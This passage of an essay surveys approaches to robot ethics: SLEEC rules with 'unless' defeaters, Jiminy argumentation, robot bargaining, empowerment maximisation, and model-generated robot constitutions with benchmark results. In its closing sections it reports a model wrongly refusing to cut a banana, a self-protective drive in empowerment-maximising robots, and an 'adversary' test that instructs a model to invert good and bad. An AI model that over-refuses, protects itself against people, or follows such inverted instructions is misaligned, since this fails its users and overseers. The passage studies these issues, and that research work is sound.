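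Pianca and Santucci (2022), in *Interdependence as the key for an ethical artificial autonomy*, defend a still more open approach. They call a machine that only follows predetermined instructions automatic, and argue that a truly autonomous social robot has to develop shared practices and ethical principles through continual exchanges with people. In their view, imposing such principles from above would mean giving up the robot's autonomy. They also accept that such a robot would be quite unpredictable until it had learned how to act. Most parents would prefer a Pepper without this autonomy to one that was still learning how to act around their family.

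Certifiers could accept the claim about place without going that far. They could approve an application, such as Pepper doing one job in one mall, instead of the machine itself, as with robot arms under ISO's industrial standard. The certificate might limit speed and force, restrict the robot to giving directions to adults who approach it, and name a member of staff who must respond to the robot's calls within a stated time. It could also list events, such as a frightened child, a new floor plan or a software update, that suspend the approval until somebody has reviewed it.

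The certifier could test these conditions before opening day. The design would remain open in that the mall could propose another job for Pepper after a trial, but Pepper could not give itself one. Repeated approvals would be slow and expensive, especially for a company with robots in hundreds of malls, so certifiers would need to group similar places. Grouping would bring back some of the generality criticised in the framework, though a category such as "indoor malls with a guard on each floor" is much narrower than "wherever there are humans".

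Michael Mintrom, one of the six proposers, writes for the Australia and New Zealand School of Government that little effort has gone into public policy for people's growing contact with robots. He, Sumartojo and their Monash colleague Lisa Grocott are working on a project, funded by the Australian Research Council, to improve policy design for robots in public spaces.

### Who pays when responsibility comes later

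Sumartojo and colleagues also ask how people might develop a broader understanding of accountability. Reinmund and colleagues usefully distinguish backward-looking responsibility, which concerns praise or blame for something that has happened, from forward-looking responsibility, which is an obligation to bring about some future state. People plausibly work out blame gradually, as facts emerge and those involved explain themselves, but an injured person needs money before that process is over.

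Suppose Pepper moves towards a lost child, who runs away from it, falls and breaks her wrist. The mall chose the robot, a contractor wrote its script, the manufacturer supplied the face detection, and a guard ignored its call. An investigation might take a year. If compensation had to wait for the result, the family would pay the costs in the meantime, and the other parties would have a reason to prolong the dispute.

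A law could instead require the mall to carry insurance, as Florida's does for operators of pavement robots. The insurer would pay the family promptly and recover the money from whoever turns out to be at fault. People would then know in advance who pays first, even if they could not yet know who was to blame. The claim that accountability is continually made therefore does not justify leaving the duty to compensate unsettled.

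Variable autonomy makes it harder to assign blame after an accident, because control may have changed hands shortly before. Reinmund and colleagues ask who should be accountable if control changes unexpectedly, and they note that responsibility for past events depends on knowing what happened and what caused it. A log of every switch and request for help would settle some of this. It could show that Pepper called the guard two minutes before the child fell and got no reply, but people would still have to decide whether the mall should have had a second guard on duty.

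## Rule sets drawn up with the people affected

When Monash staff decided that Pepper should leave lost children to a person, they were writing rules for a robot. A company that wanted such rules for a hundred robots would need a more orderly way to turn people's objections into instructions and to check that the instructions don't conflict. Researchers have proposed several methods for this. Each turns the norms of a robot's stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in how it behaves, into something a machine can run.

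### From a principle to an "unless"

*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for writing "SLEEC" (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. One principle can produce norms of all five kinds. For example, respecting the dignity of a woman who receives care may require a robot to address her as "Professor" (social), keep her medical details confidential (legal), let her make her own tea if she wants to (ethical), leave doors open so that she can move about (empathetic) and help her put on religious clothing (cultural).

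Their main example is a robot, still under development, that helps a person dress at home. It has moving arms, cameras, voice recognition, control of the lights and curtains, and a link to a remote support team. They write a rule for it in five stages:

1. Stakeholders choose the principles that matter for the job, without ranking them. For dressing, these include autonomy, privacy and the avoidance of harm.
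2. They find a concrete stand-in for each principle and connect it to something the robot can do. Following instructions stands in for respecting autonomy, which gives a default rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them.
3. They look for ways in which the rule could offend against another principle. If the user is undressed, open curtains would expose her.
4. They decide which principle matters more in that situation and add a defeater, an "unless" clause that cancels or changes the default. The robot now opens the curtains unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and tells her why.
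5. They check the longer rule for new problems. A refusal may upset the user badly, so they add another defeater: if she is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains after all.

If they find a new problem, they return to the third stage. They stop when further changes would not make them more confident in the rule.

Let *o* mean that the user has told the robot to open the curtains, *u* that she is undressed and *d* that she is highly distressed. The robot opens the curtains if

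*o* ∧ (¬*u* ∨ *d*),

that is, if she has asked and is either not undressed or highly distressed. It refuses only a request from someone who is undressed and fairly calm.

With these rules, people have already weighed privacy against autonomy for one room and one task, and anyone can read their decision. Under Asimov's First Law, the robot would have had to decide whether an open curtain counts as harm.

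The curtain rule they settled on is not very good. A woman who asks politely is refused, while one who becomes upset enough gets her way, so the rule encourages people to make a scene. The privacy at stake is also her own, and she may know that she is undressed and that her window faces an empty field. It would be better for the robot to remind her that she is undressed and ask whether to go ahead. Townsend and colleagues use a defeater of this sort elsewhere, in a rule that has the robot pick clothes to suit the user's recorded gender and cultural preference "unless the user advises otherwise". Still, the flaw in the curtain rule is easy to spot and repair because the rule is written down, whereas a reader could not have found it in a general instruction to respect dignity.

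The robot would judge distress from the user's speech and face, and Townsend and colleagues add a rule that it must tell her it is doing this, since a proposed European law might require it. Distress also comes in degrees. To represent them, Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, express SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. "She is highly distressed" might be true to degree 0.6, for example, but somebody still has to decide what the robot should do in that case.

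### Finding rules that clash

One rule with two defeaters is easy to check by eye, but a working robot may need dozens of rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gives SLEEC rules a precise logical form so that standard software can analyse them. One example is a SAT solver, which searches for true and false values that satisfy a set of logical statements all at once.

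Townsend and colleagues list another rule about curtains. When dressing the user, the robot closes the curtains unless it is on the third floor or above. To look for a conflict, an engineer would use the solver to check whether any situation requires the robot to open and close the curtains at the same time.

In the case the solver finds, a woman on the ground floor becomes highly distressed while the robot is dressing her and tells it to open the curtains. The longer rule requires the robot to open them, and the dressing rule requires it to close them. The rules conflict if "when dressing the user" means throughout dressing, but not if it means once at the start. The people who wrote the dressing rule may never have considered the difference, and this case gives them a reason to decide which they meant.

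A similar search finds redundant rules, which require nothing that the others don't already require. The solver looks for a situation in which the robot would break the rule being tested while obeying all the others. If there is none, the rule can be removed. For example, "When the user is fully dressed and asks for the curtains to be opened, open them" would be redundant, since the default already covers it.

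The curtain example has five yes-or-no conditions (whether the user has asked, is undressed, is distressed, is being dressed, and lives on a high floor), which make 32 combinations. A person could check them all. Forty conditions make about 1.1 trillion combinations, but a solver can usually search them without trying each one.

However, the solver works only with the conditions people have given it, so it would not detect that the exception for high floors is a mistake in a flat opposite a tower block. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* therefore also requires a comprehensive ethical review of the whole system.

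SLEEC rules are also narrower in scope than Asimov's laws. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that they specify how a system should respond to particular conditions while it is running, and do not determine its overall objectives. The robot's purpose is still to get someone dressed, and the rules restrict how it may do that.

### A council of arguments

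The people who write SLEEC rules settle their disagreements before the robot starts work. In *Building Jiminy Cricket*, named after Pinocchio's conscience, Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018) proposed a system that would settle disagreements between stakeholders as cases arise. Since no family or police force can be on call for every device, each stakeholder would have an "avatar" that stores the stakeholder's norms and generates arguments from them.

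The example is a smart home rather than a robot. Its sensors detect a teenager smoking marijuana in a place where that is illegal. The home can do nothing, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police. The system turns the stakeholders' norms and its own observations into five arguments.

| Source | Argument | Values promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Parents | This is bad behaviour, so tell the parents, and once they know, do not alert the police. | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
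| Law | A minor who smokes marijuana is breaking the law, so alert the police. | Health, legality |
| Manufacturer | Do good to customers, so do not report them unless the law requires it. | Good to consumers, privacy |
| Teenager | If the smoking is for a medical purpose, nobody may infer that it is illegal. | None |
| Observation | The smoking is recreational. | None |

One argument attacks another if it contradicts the other's conclusion, an assumption the other relies on, or the step from the other's premises to its conclusion. The parents' argument and the law's argument attack each other because the home cannot both alert the police and not alert them. The teenager's argument attacks the step from smoking to illegality in the law's argument. The observation attacks the teenager's assumption that the purpose is medical.

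An argument is acceptable relative to a set of arguments if the set defends it, which means that every attacker of the argument is attacked by some member of the set. To find possible decisions, the system looks for sets whose members do not attack one another and are all acceptable relative to the set. It must also be impossible to add more arguments to the set and still meet both conditions.

Nothing attacks the observation, so it belongs in every such set, and the teenager's argument fails. Two sets remain. One contains the observation and the law's argument, and leads to a call to the police. The other contains it and the arguments of the parents and the manufacturer, and leaves the matter to the parents.

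To choose between them, Liao and colleagues assume that legality ranks highest, followed by responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, and health. Under what they call the democratic principle, one set of values is at least as good as another if, for every value in the second, the first contains one ranked at least as high. Legality outranks everything on the parents' side, so the home calls the police. They also try an "elitist" principle, which in effect compares the lowest-ranked value on each side. Health is lowest on both sides, so the result is a tie.

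The democratic principle compares values rather than counting votes. When all the values are ranked in a single order, as they are here, it compares only the highest value on each side. If responsibility ranked above legality, the same arguments would lead the home to tell the parents but not the police. Liao and colleagues did not want the law to prevail automatically, but ranking legality first has that effect whenever only one of the remaining sets promotes it. This is close to the strict ranking of Asimov's laws, except that it applies after the arguments have eliminated some of the options. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they took the ranking as given, and suggest that certifiers might supply it, or that users might choose their own for a device that cannot do much damage.

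Much also depends on how someone translates a stakeholder's view into an argument. The manufacturer's norm makes an exception for reports that the law requires, as it does in this example. On a plain reading, the manufacturer should therefore agree with the law, but the model puts it on the parents' side. Correcting this would not change the result here, but it might in a closer case.

The system works best when the facts favour the teenager. If the sensors had shown that the smoking was medical, the observation of recreational smoking would be removed and nothing would attack the teenager's argument, which would then defeat the legal system's. The home would decide not to call the police without needing to rank values or count votes.

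According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), argumentation may also make a system's decisions easier to explain, because it conveys a notion of cause. The explanation that Liao and colleagues work out for the smart home is only partly successful. Part of it is circular, since the law's argument stands because the parents' argument fails, and vice versa. The explanation also mentions the ranking that decided the matter, but a parent visited by the police would want to know who chose that ranking.

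### Doing without a general ranking

Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, no longer build in a general ranking of stakeholders or values, because people may never agree on one. If every stakeholder's norms recommend the same action, such as sounding the alarm when a hospital fills with smoke, the system recommends it. Otherwise it tries three methods in order:

- It checks whether the stakeholders' arguments, taken together, already settle the matter.
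- It pools their norms, so that one stakeholder's norm can supply a step missing from another's argument.
- If neither method works, it applies norms of its own about whose view takes precedence in that kind of situation. The law might prevail when lives are in danger, for example.

One example is a smart speaker that overhears a plan that could kill many people. Under the manufacturer's norms, the speaker should record without permission when it detects a grave danger, and being registered in Norway counts as doing business there. Under the law, a company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, Europe's data-protection regulation. Neither of the two norms about Norway creates a duty by itself, but when the system combines them, it can derive a duty for the manufacturer to comply with the GDPR, which conflicts with the norm about recording.

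The householder's norms conflict, because a device that collects data must protect its users' privacy and a device that learns of a grave danger must report it. The formal model treats protecting privacy as contrary to reporting, but does not treat reporting as contrary to protecting privacy, so only the privacy argument attacks the other. On the householder's norms alone, the privacy argument wins and the speaker does not report the plan.

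Few householders would want that. Other stakeholders' norms come in later, and Liao and colleagues say their goal is to let people specify and discuss their recommendations, not to solve this dilemma. But in this case the list of what contradicts what settles a moral question for one of the stakeholders, even though it looks like a technical detail. Designers should show people that list as well as the norms.

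### Robots that bargain

SLEEC rules and Jiminy combine several people's views about what one machine should do. Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025), in *RobEthiChor*, consider robots that act for different people and need to use the same space, such as a lift or a narrow corridor. They distinguish "hard ethics", the rules that authorities set for a particular field, from "soft ethics", an individual's own preferences. Robots must comply with hard ethics and may negotiate only over soft ethics.

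In one scenario, two robots guide wheelchairs through an airport, one carrying Alice, an athlete with an injured leg, and the other carrying Bob, who is elderly and late for his flight. Alice and Bob have each used an app to grade their "dispositions", meaning how willing they are to behave in certain ways in a given context. At the airport they add their current status, such as "injured" or "elderly", and scan their boarding passes. When the robots detect that they need the same resource, they exchange offers, using the grades to calculate how well each outcome fits their users' ethics.

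In a much simplified example with invented numbers, Alice, who is injured, and Bob, who is elderly and in a hurry, both want to use a lift with room for one wheelchair. Each robot compares its user's need to go first with the user's willingness to give way to someone in the other person's situation, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Alice's need is 0.5 and her willingness is 0.8, so her robot offers to wait. Bob's need is 0.9 and his willingness is 0.4, so his robot asks to go first. The robots agree immediately. If Alice's willingness were only 0.3, both robots would ask to go first and they would have to bargain.

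Memon and colleagues implemented the system on real robots and had pairs of them negotiate over contested resources. The robots reached agreement in more than 73% of the scenarios and took 0.67 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a lift. In the remaining scenarios they did not agree, and robots at a lift door would then need a fallback. A fixed rule such as "first come, first served" would do.

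Two robots may also agree on an order that puts the wrong person first or that would not have satisfied Alice and Bob. In the simplified version, Alice waits whenever she meets an older person in a hurry, while someone who rates his own willingness at zero never waits for anybody, so the scheme puts considerate people at a disadvantage. Because users report their own status, a healthy passenger could also claim to be injured. The airport could avoid both problems with a hard rule that gives priority to whoever would otherwise miss a flight, which the robots could check against the boarding passes.

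People without a robot have no part in the bargaining. Memon and colleagues cite figures showing that between 1.2% and 2.4% of passengers at major airports ask for special assistance, and that 54% of those need a wheelchair from the entrance to the gate. Even if every passenger who needs a wheelchair had a robot, about 99% of passengers would not. A father with a pushchair waiting for the same lift has no profile and makes no offers, so the two robots could reach a perfect agreement that ignores him.

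### Who is invited

Townsend and colleagues want to consult users, carers, health workers, advocacy groups, developers, lawyers, philosophers, community leaders and members of the public. No organiser can invite everyone in all these groups, and whoever chooses the participants influences the rules. The British principles for designers, builders and users, for example, came from invited experts. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, report the conclusions of a 2023 seminar of researchers and admit that they mostly represent the wealthy countries of the Global North. They call for a broader range of viewpoints in future versions.

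The same roadmap discusses a pizza delivery robot and mentions people who would share the pavement with it, including people with pushchairs, children on their own and people with mobility problems. An organiser could begin by listing who passes through the place where any robot will work, which would be a better starting point than the maker's customers.

Being consulted may also give people less influence than it seems to. In the smart-home example, the parents contribute three norms on the family's behalf, while the teenager whose behaviour is at issue contributes one objection. A visiting friend who was also smoking would contribute nothing. Liao and colleagues also point out that a user who writes her norms after reading everyone else's may have an unfair advantage.

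Nobody can consult bystanders in advance if their identity is unknown until the robot meets them. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a test that others can apply on the bystanders' behalf. Using a system in its intended setting is acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably object. The paper builds this test into an assurance case, the kind of structured argument that engineers write to persuade a regulator that an aircraft is safe. The case must show, with evidence, that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. Porter, Habli and colleagues still intend the people directly affected to help write and check each case.

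This test also protects minorities better than a vote would. The wheelchair user whom the delivery robot left in the road in Pittsburgh could reasonably object, and her objection is enough, however many people like the robot. The weak point is the word "reasonably", which also has an open texture. Somebody has to decide whether a shopkeeper who finds the robots ugly has a reasonable objection.

Jiminy's designers explicitly reject majority rule. Townsend and colleagues leave the choice between competing principles to the stakeholders' "considered judgement", which in practice could mean the view of the largest or loudest group. They expect discussion to leave some conflicts unresolved and want a policy for those. They also doubt that letting a machine decide a hard moral question would end the argument, because people would then dispute the machine's legitimacy.

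So some people will lose in some cases. Araiza-Illan and colleagues hold that a robot should behave in ways that everyone affected has "sufficient reason to accept", including people whose interests it overrides. SLEEC rules already come with part of the record this would require. Townsend and colleagues mark the first curtain defeater as good for privacy and explainability, but bad for autonomy and psychological health. If they marked effects on groups of people in the same way, readers could see whether one group kept losing across the rules.

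### The case without an "unless"

Suppose the woman with the dressing robot is fully clothed and asks it to open the curtains while her sister is changing in the same room. The defeater covers only the user, so the robot opens the curtains. When the rules were drawn up, nobody foresaw this situation or consulted the sister, who is a bystander.

Townsend and colleagues accept that they can never be sure they have found every defeater. They cite Alan Turing's 1950 remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances, and add that a rule with all its exceptions would be impossibly long. They think a good process for adding exceptions is the most anyone can offer.

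When a robot meets a case nobody foresaw, no "unless" applies and it follows the default. The default therefore deserves more care than any single exception. Opening the curtains on request is a reasonable default because it seldom does lasting damage. For lifting a frail person out of bed, the default should probably be to wait and call someone.

Jiminy has the same limitation, since it handles only the kinds of situation its stakeholders predicted. Liao and colleagues reply that lawmakers do not foresee everything either, and that people amend the law when a new threat appears. The comparison holds only partly, because a robot has no judge to apply its old norms to a new case. The dressing robot could use its support team somewhat like a judge if it had a rule to ask when unsure. But a robot that only checks whether the user is undressed would not be unsure about the sister, so it would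 not ask.

SLEEC rules are still fixed rules, since nobody revises them while the robot operates. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a process in which developers validate the requirements, build them into the agent and verify them before deploying it. Jiminy constructs new arguments for each case, but from norms that people wrote beforehand. Its 2018 version also assumes that the stakeholders' values will stay the same for as long as the device lasts, which is unlikely in a family with a teenager. RobEthiChor departs furthest from fixed rules, since users can update their status at any time, though its bargaining procedure and its hard ethics do not change.

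These methods therefore keep fixed rules but improve how people write them. Unlike Asimov's laws, a SLEEC rule covers one task in one kind of place, draws on people who know that place, and has exceptions that people can inspect. It is also easy to revise. For example, adding an "unless" clause for when someone else in the room is undressed takes one line. A solver can check the clause against the other rules, and the maker can send it to every robot of that type, although the robots must also be able to detect the other person.

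But somebody has to report the problem first. The father at the lift and the sister each know what went wrong, but neither bought the robot or has any reason to know who wrote its rules. San Mateo County's requirement that businesses keep a public log of complaints about their robots would help if the people who maintain the rules had to read it.

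## A quantity to maximise, or rules drawn from data

The people who write SLEEC rules have to think of a case before they can add an "unless" for it. Two groups of researchers have tried to rely less on this foresight. Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, replaced rules with a quantity that a robot can calculate in situations nobody has described to it. Researchers at Google DeepMind kept written rules but had AI models produce them in bulk from pictures and stories in which something goes wrong.

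### Empowerment

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, accept the spirit of Asimov's laws but share the objection that their wording is ambiguous. They add that robots perceive the world so differently from people that the two may never share a language. They therefore looked for a quantity a robot could maximise without understanding language. Quanta Magazine's *How to build a robot that wants to change the world* (2017) contrasts this bottom-up approach with top-down definitions of how machines should behave.

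Their quantity, empowerment, measures how much an agent (a person or a robot) can influence what it will perceive a few moments later:

*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*), where *I*(*A*; *S*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

*A* is a sequence of actions over a set number of steps, and *S* is what the agent's sensors register at the end. *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about that result, in bits, before the actions are known, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The difference is the mutual information between actions and results. Empowerment is its maximum over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, so it depends on what the agent could do, not on what it will do.

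Suppose a woman stands on a floor divided into square cells. In one step she can stay put or move to any of the four neighbouring cells, and her moves always succeed. Her action determines where she ends up, so *H*(*S* | *A*) is zero. *H*(*S*) is greatest when all five results are equally likely, which makes her empowerment log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. If a robot then parks in the cell to her east, trying to go east has the same result as standing still. Four results remain, and her empowerment falls to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would compare this with the value for each cell it could move to, and would move out of her way.

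Empowerment depends on how much her choices affect where she ends up, not only on how many options she has. If the floor were so slippery that every step landed her in one of the five cells at random, she could still end up in any of them, but her empowerment would be zero because her choices would make no difference.

### Three versions for three laws

Salge and Polani match each of Asimov's laws to a different pair of actions and perceptions.

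| Asimov's law | What the robot maximises | Whose actions | Whose later perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Human empowerment | The person's | The person's |
| Second | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The person's | The robot's |
| Third | Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's |

Maximising human empowerment protects people because death reduces it to zero, and an injury that stops someone walking reduces it sharply. In one simulation, a laser beam bars a person's way across a room, and the robot can block the beam with its body unharmed. When the person is close enough to cross, her empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam, so a robot that maximised it would go there and let her through, without needing a rule about lasers. It would also avoid standing right beside her, where it would be in her way.

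The kerb ramp in Pittsburgh shows the method at its best. Suppose a wheelchair user in the road could reach 20 cells of road and 20 of pavement in the next few seconds, but could get onto the pavement only by a ramp that takes up one cell. Her empowerment is log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. A robot that parks on the ramp cuts her off from the whole pavement, which lowers her empowerment by one bit. A pedestrian who can step over the kerb loses only one of the 40 cells, which reduces his by 0.04 bits. A robot using this measure would therefore leave the ramp much more readily for her than for him, even if its makers had never thought about ramps.

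Transfer empowerment keeps the robot where the person's actions can affect it and rewards it for reacting to them reliably. The person can then learn which gesture produces which response and control the robot without words. This does not make the robot obedient. Salge and Polani note that the calculation does not depend on which reaction follows which action, so long as the reactions are consistent. A robot that always went left when she pointed right would score as well as an obedient one. She could get used to that, but a stranger who tried to wave the robot away from a child might send it towards the child.

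A robot that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to protect itself, since a broken robot can influence nothing. In an earlier experiment, a physical robot maximising empowerment followed a person around obstacles, keeping clear of walls and avoiding a narrow passage. But unpredictable people make the results of a robot's actions less certain, which lowers its empowerment, so a robot that maximised only this quantity would tend to move away from them. In a computer game, a companion character kept out of the player's line of fire because its model treated every action by the player as equally likely, including shooting it. Its designers could reduce this avoidance by adding an assumption that the player meant well. Without a similar assumption, a household robot would probably keep away from toddlers.

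The three quantities can conflict. Salge and Polani reject a strict ranking because human empowerment would then decide nearly every choice, just as the First Law kept the car in its driveway. A weighted sum avoids this problem. In the game, a companion using this sum first saved itself from death while the player took minor damage, then removed the enemies threatening the player. This breaks the order of Asimov's laws, but the player may well prefer losing a little health to losing the companion.

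The weights are still arbitrary. Salge and Polani conjecture that a robot would not need them if it maximised human empowerment over a long enough period, because it would then preserve itself and stay within reach to be useful later. They do not demonstrate this, and the method has most trouble with long periods.

### When more options are not better

Salge and Polani call the time horizon, or how far ahead the robot looks, a critical limitation. For example, an anaesthetic reduces a patient's empowerment to nothing for several hours. A robot that looked one minute ahead would have reason to keep the anaesthetist away from her, while one that looked a year ahead might predict that the operation would let her walk again. A robot with a short horizon could protect someone from a bullet or a fall into a pit, but it would object to any restriction whose benefits come later, such as the environmental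 laws that Salge and Polani give as an example.

A longer horizon does not help when somebody gives up an option on purpose. For example, a writer might ask her robot to keep her phone until the evening so that she can work. Handing it back at noon would raise her empowerment. Her request has no special weight in the calculation, because transfer empowerment measures only how much she can influence the robot.

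The measure also gives every distinguishable result equal value. A robot lowers the measure for the woman on the grid by 0.32 bits whether it blocks the cell in front of a bathroom door or an empty corner. If she could take more steps, the calculation would include the cells behind the door, but then a large empty storeroom would add more to the measure than a small bathroom.

Designers can change this by choosing which sensors to include in their model of the person. For an agent that senses only its position, only mobility counts, whereas for one with vision, the views it can reach may count too. Salge and Polani acknowledge that this choice greatly affects which of a person's abilities the robot protects. So somebody still has to decide what matters to people, and few users would think to look for that decision in a list of sensors. The paper also gives no way to weigh one person's bits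 against another's, which a robot would need when two people want the same lift.

Salge and Polani don't claim to have a complete theory of how robots should behave. If they did, these objections would defeat it. They treat safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main job, and one use they propose for empowerment is choosing between equally good ways of doing that job. Empowerment looks well suited to this. A linen trolley that has to wait in a corridor could pick the spot that takes the fewest options away from passers-by, without a list of every door, ramp and handrail it must not block.

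### The cost of looking ahead

With five actions available at each step, there are 125 possible sequences of three steps, about 9.8 million of ten and 95 trillion of twenty. If a step takes half a second, twenty steps cover only ten seconds. On the noiseless grid, a program can ignore the sequences and count cells, but in a real corridor it has to work out the probable results of each sequence and repeat the calculation for every position the robot might take up.

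A program can shorten the calculation by discarding sequences of actions that add little, testing only a sample of sequences, or training a neural network to estimate the answer. Sampling works well only where actions have predictable results, which is seldom true near people. The standard calculation also fixes each sequence in advance, so it cannot account for a person and a robot reacting to each other during the sequence.

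The robot also needs to pick out the person and know what she can do and perceive. If it mistook the wheelchair user for a pedestrian, it would calculate that parking on the ramp would reduce her empowerment by only 0.04 bits. Salge and Polani avoid the word "harm", but their robot would still need most of the perception that the First Law requires. They demonstrated human empowerment in a simulated room and a computer game, which is evidence that the calculation can produce sensible behaviour, but not that a robot could carry it out in a hospital.

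### Rules written by a model

In 2009 roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws were in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* cites this remark and points out that the obstacle is gone. The paper is by Pierre Sermanet and four other researchers, mostly known for work on robot learning at Google DeepMind. Large language models take English as input, so a developer can place a list of rules in front of every request. A list used this way to direct or check a robot's actions is called a robot constitution.

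Earlier researchers had written one by hand. Sermanet and his colleagues doubted that a few people could think of enough rules, so they had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that handles both images and text, generate them:

1. The process starts with an ordinary picture of a home or office, taken by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
2. The model proposes a change that makes the scene risky, such as adding a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table. An image generator makes the change.
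3. The model writes several contexts for the new picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg suits a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the dinner table.
4. The model writes rules that would prevent the bad instructions, for example "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
5. A merging program builds the constitution one rule at a time. It asks a model whether each new rule has ethical problems or overlaps with one already on the list.

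*SciFi-Benchmark*, by three of the same researchers, applied a similar process to 824 works, mostly science fiction but including 95 scientific books. The model worked from memory, without reading the texts. It recalled moments when a robot or AI made an important decision, and invented alternative decisions and rules. Its memory was imperfect. For example, it said the computer in *The Terminator* launched nuclear weapons to save the planet, but in the film the computer sees people as a threat to itself. The researchers reasonably reply that a misremembered plot can still pose a good dilemma. They obtained more than 13,000 rules. To assemble a merged list of 128, the program rejected 1,446 rules for overlapping and 579 for ethical problems.

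Models also amended the rules. In one version, a model generated a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, added a qualification to cover it, and repeated the process. For Asimov's First Law, it generated the case of a robot refusing to perform life-saving surgery, and added a qualification about minimising harm. One rule drawn from the play *R.U.R.* let a robot use violence in immediate self-defence, and the model amended it to exclude self-defence that put any human at risk. These amendments resemble the defeaters in SLEEC rules, but they came from a model rather than from nurses or residents.

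Some of the generated rules are odd, such as "I should avoid touching door handles without adult supervision". The researchers suggest that a healthcare facility might want this rule, but it would make most robots useless. They insist that people must review and edit any constitution before using it, and they offer theirs for research only.

### What the scores show

The researchers tested the constitutions on two sets of questions. SciFi-Benchmark uses the recalled dilemmas, while the ASIMOV Benchmark covers the altered pictures, ethical dilemmas and injuries. For the injury questions, a model turned emergency-room reports from about 100 American hospitals into short scenes, such as one in which a man slicing carrots may or may not use the slicer's guard. The published constitutions contain no rules from these reports, so the injury questions test whether rules drawn from pictures work on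 different material.

In each case a model reads a constitution and a situation, and judges whether a proposed action violates the rules. The score is the share of its judgments that match people's opinions about whether the action is undesirable. Guessing would score about 50%. The researchers also tried an "adversary" mode, in which they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. All scores in this table are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

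| Rules given to the model | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once by a model | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Generated rules with the best average on that test | 87.7% | 80.9% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

The summary of the ASIMOV work reports a top score of 84.3%, which is the average of 87.7% and 80.9%. In normal use, the best generated constitution scores only about four percentage points higher than no constitution, with Asimov's laws in between. Some of that lead is probably luck, because the researchers chose the best of 339 constitutions using the same questions they scored it on. If every labelled answer counted equally, the generated constitution's advantage over Asimov's laws would be about 30 answers out of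 1,140. A constitution consisting only of the words "Do no harm" scored 86.3%.

The model without a constitution was also asked whether an action was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether the action breaks a given rule. This difference matters most in adversary mode, where a model with no rules is following its instructions when it calls good actions bad.

The summary lists 95.8% as the highest score on the science-fiction questions and says it came from generated constitutions. In the full results, that score is for Asimov's laws with one amendment, and the best fully generated constitution among the main results scored 94.2%. These percentages are based on the 189 answers on which all three human raters agreed, so the model got 181 right with the amended laws, 172 with Asimov's original laws, and 150 without a constitution. The robots and AIs in the stories made the decision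 people wanted only 21.2% of the time, which is unsurprising because writers need conflict for their plots.

Amending rules does not reliably improve them either. The amendment that helped Asimov's laws on the science-fiction questions made them worse on the ASIMOV questions and much worse in both adversary tests. Five rounds of amendments raised the score of a generated list of 32 rules from 79.1% to 86.7% in normal mode, so amending can work, but somebody has to test each new version.

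### The interpreter supplies the judgment

Written rules have returned, but they depend heavily on the model that interprets them. "Do no harm" gives a robot almost no guidance about chainsaws or carrots. The rule scored well because Gemini had already learned in training what most people consider harmful. A good interpreter can apply a vague rule sensibly in many cases the rule's writers never imagined, which partly answers the objection from open texture.

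The adversary tests show that a general rule fails when the interpreter's judgment fails, because the rule offers no other guidance. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that this is why longer and more specific constitutions hold up better. A model with a corrupted idea of goodness can still tell whether a robot has left a fenced area. This is a good argument for including narrow rules that need little interpretation, though the best constitution on the ASIMOV test took this to an extreme, with 128 entries and about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. Few hospital managers would read it closely, and a model that had to process it before every action would respond more slowly.

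Different models can also apply the same text differently. On the hospital-injury questions, giving Asimov's laws to Gemini 1.5 Pro lowered its score from 89.7% to 87.6%, while giving them to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo raised its score from 90.6% to 92.0%. This is weak evidence, because with only 163 labelled answers, each change amounts to two or three answers. Still, a robot may apply the same constitution differently after its supplier installs a new model, so a hospital should repeat its tests after such an update.

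The researchers also gave a model live video of a table. It correctly allowed someone to cut a banana with a knife and objected when a hand lay on the chopping board. In other trials it objected to cutting a banana on the grounds that the fruit was fragile, and to cutting an egg because its rules protected living things. Refusing the banana was clearly a mistake, but people disagree about the egg, and the researchers think communities should amend their constitutions to reflect their own values.

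Even if models already have this much common sense and a constitution barely improves their scores, there are good reasons to write one. Sermanet and colleagues argue that a shared text gives different models a common standard, helps small, fast models that know less, and lets people see and change the rules. A model can also cite the entry it relied on when it refuses an instruction.

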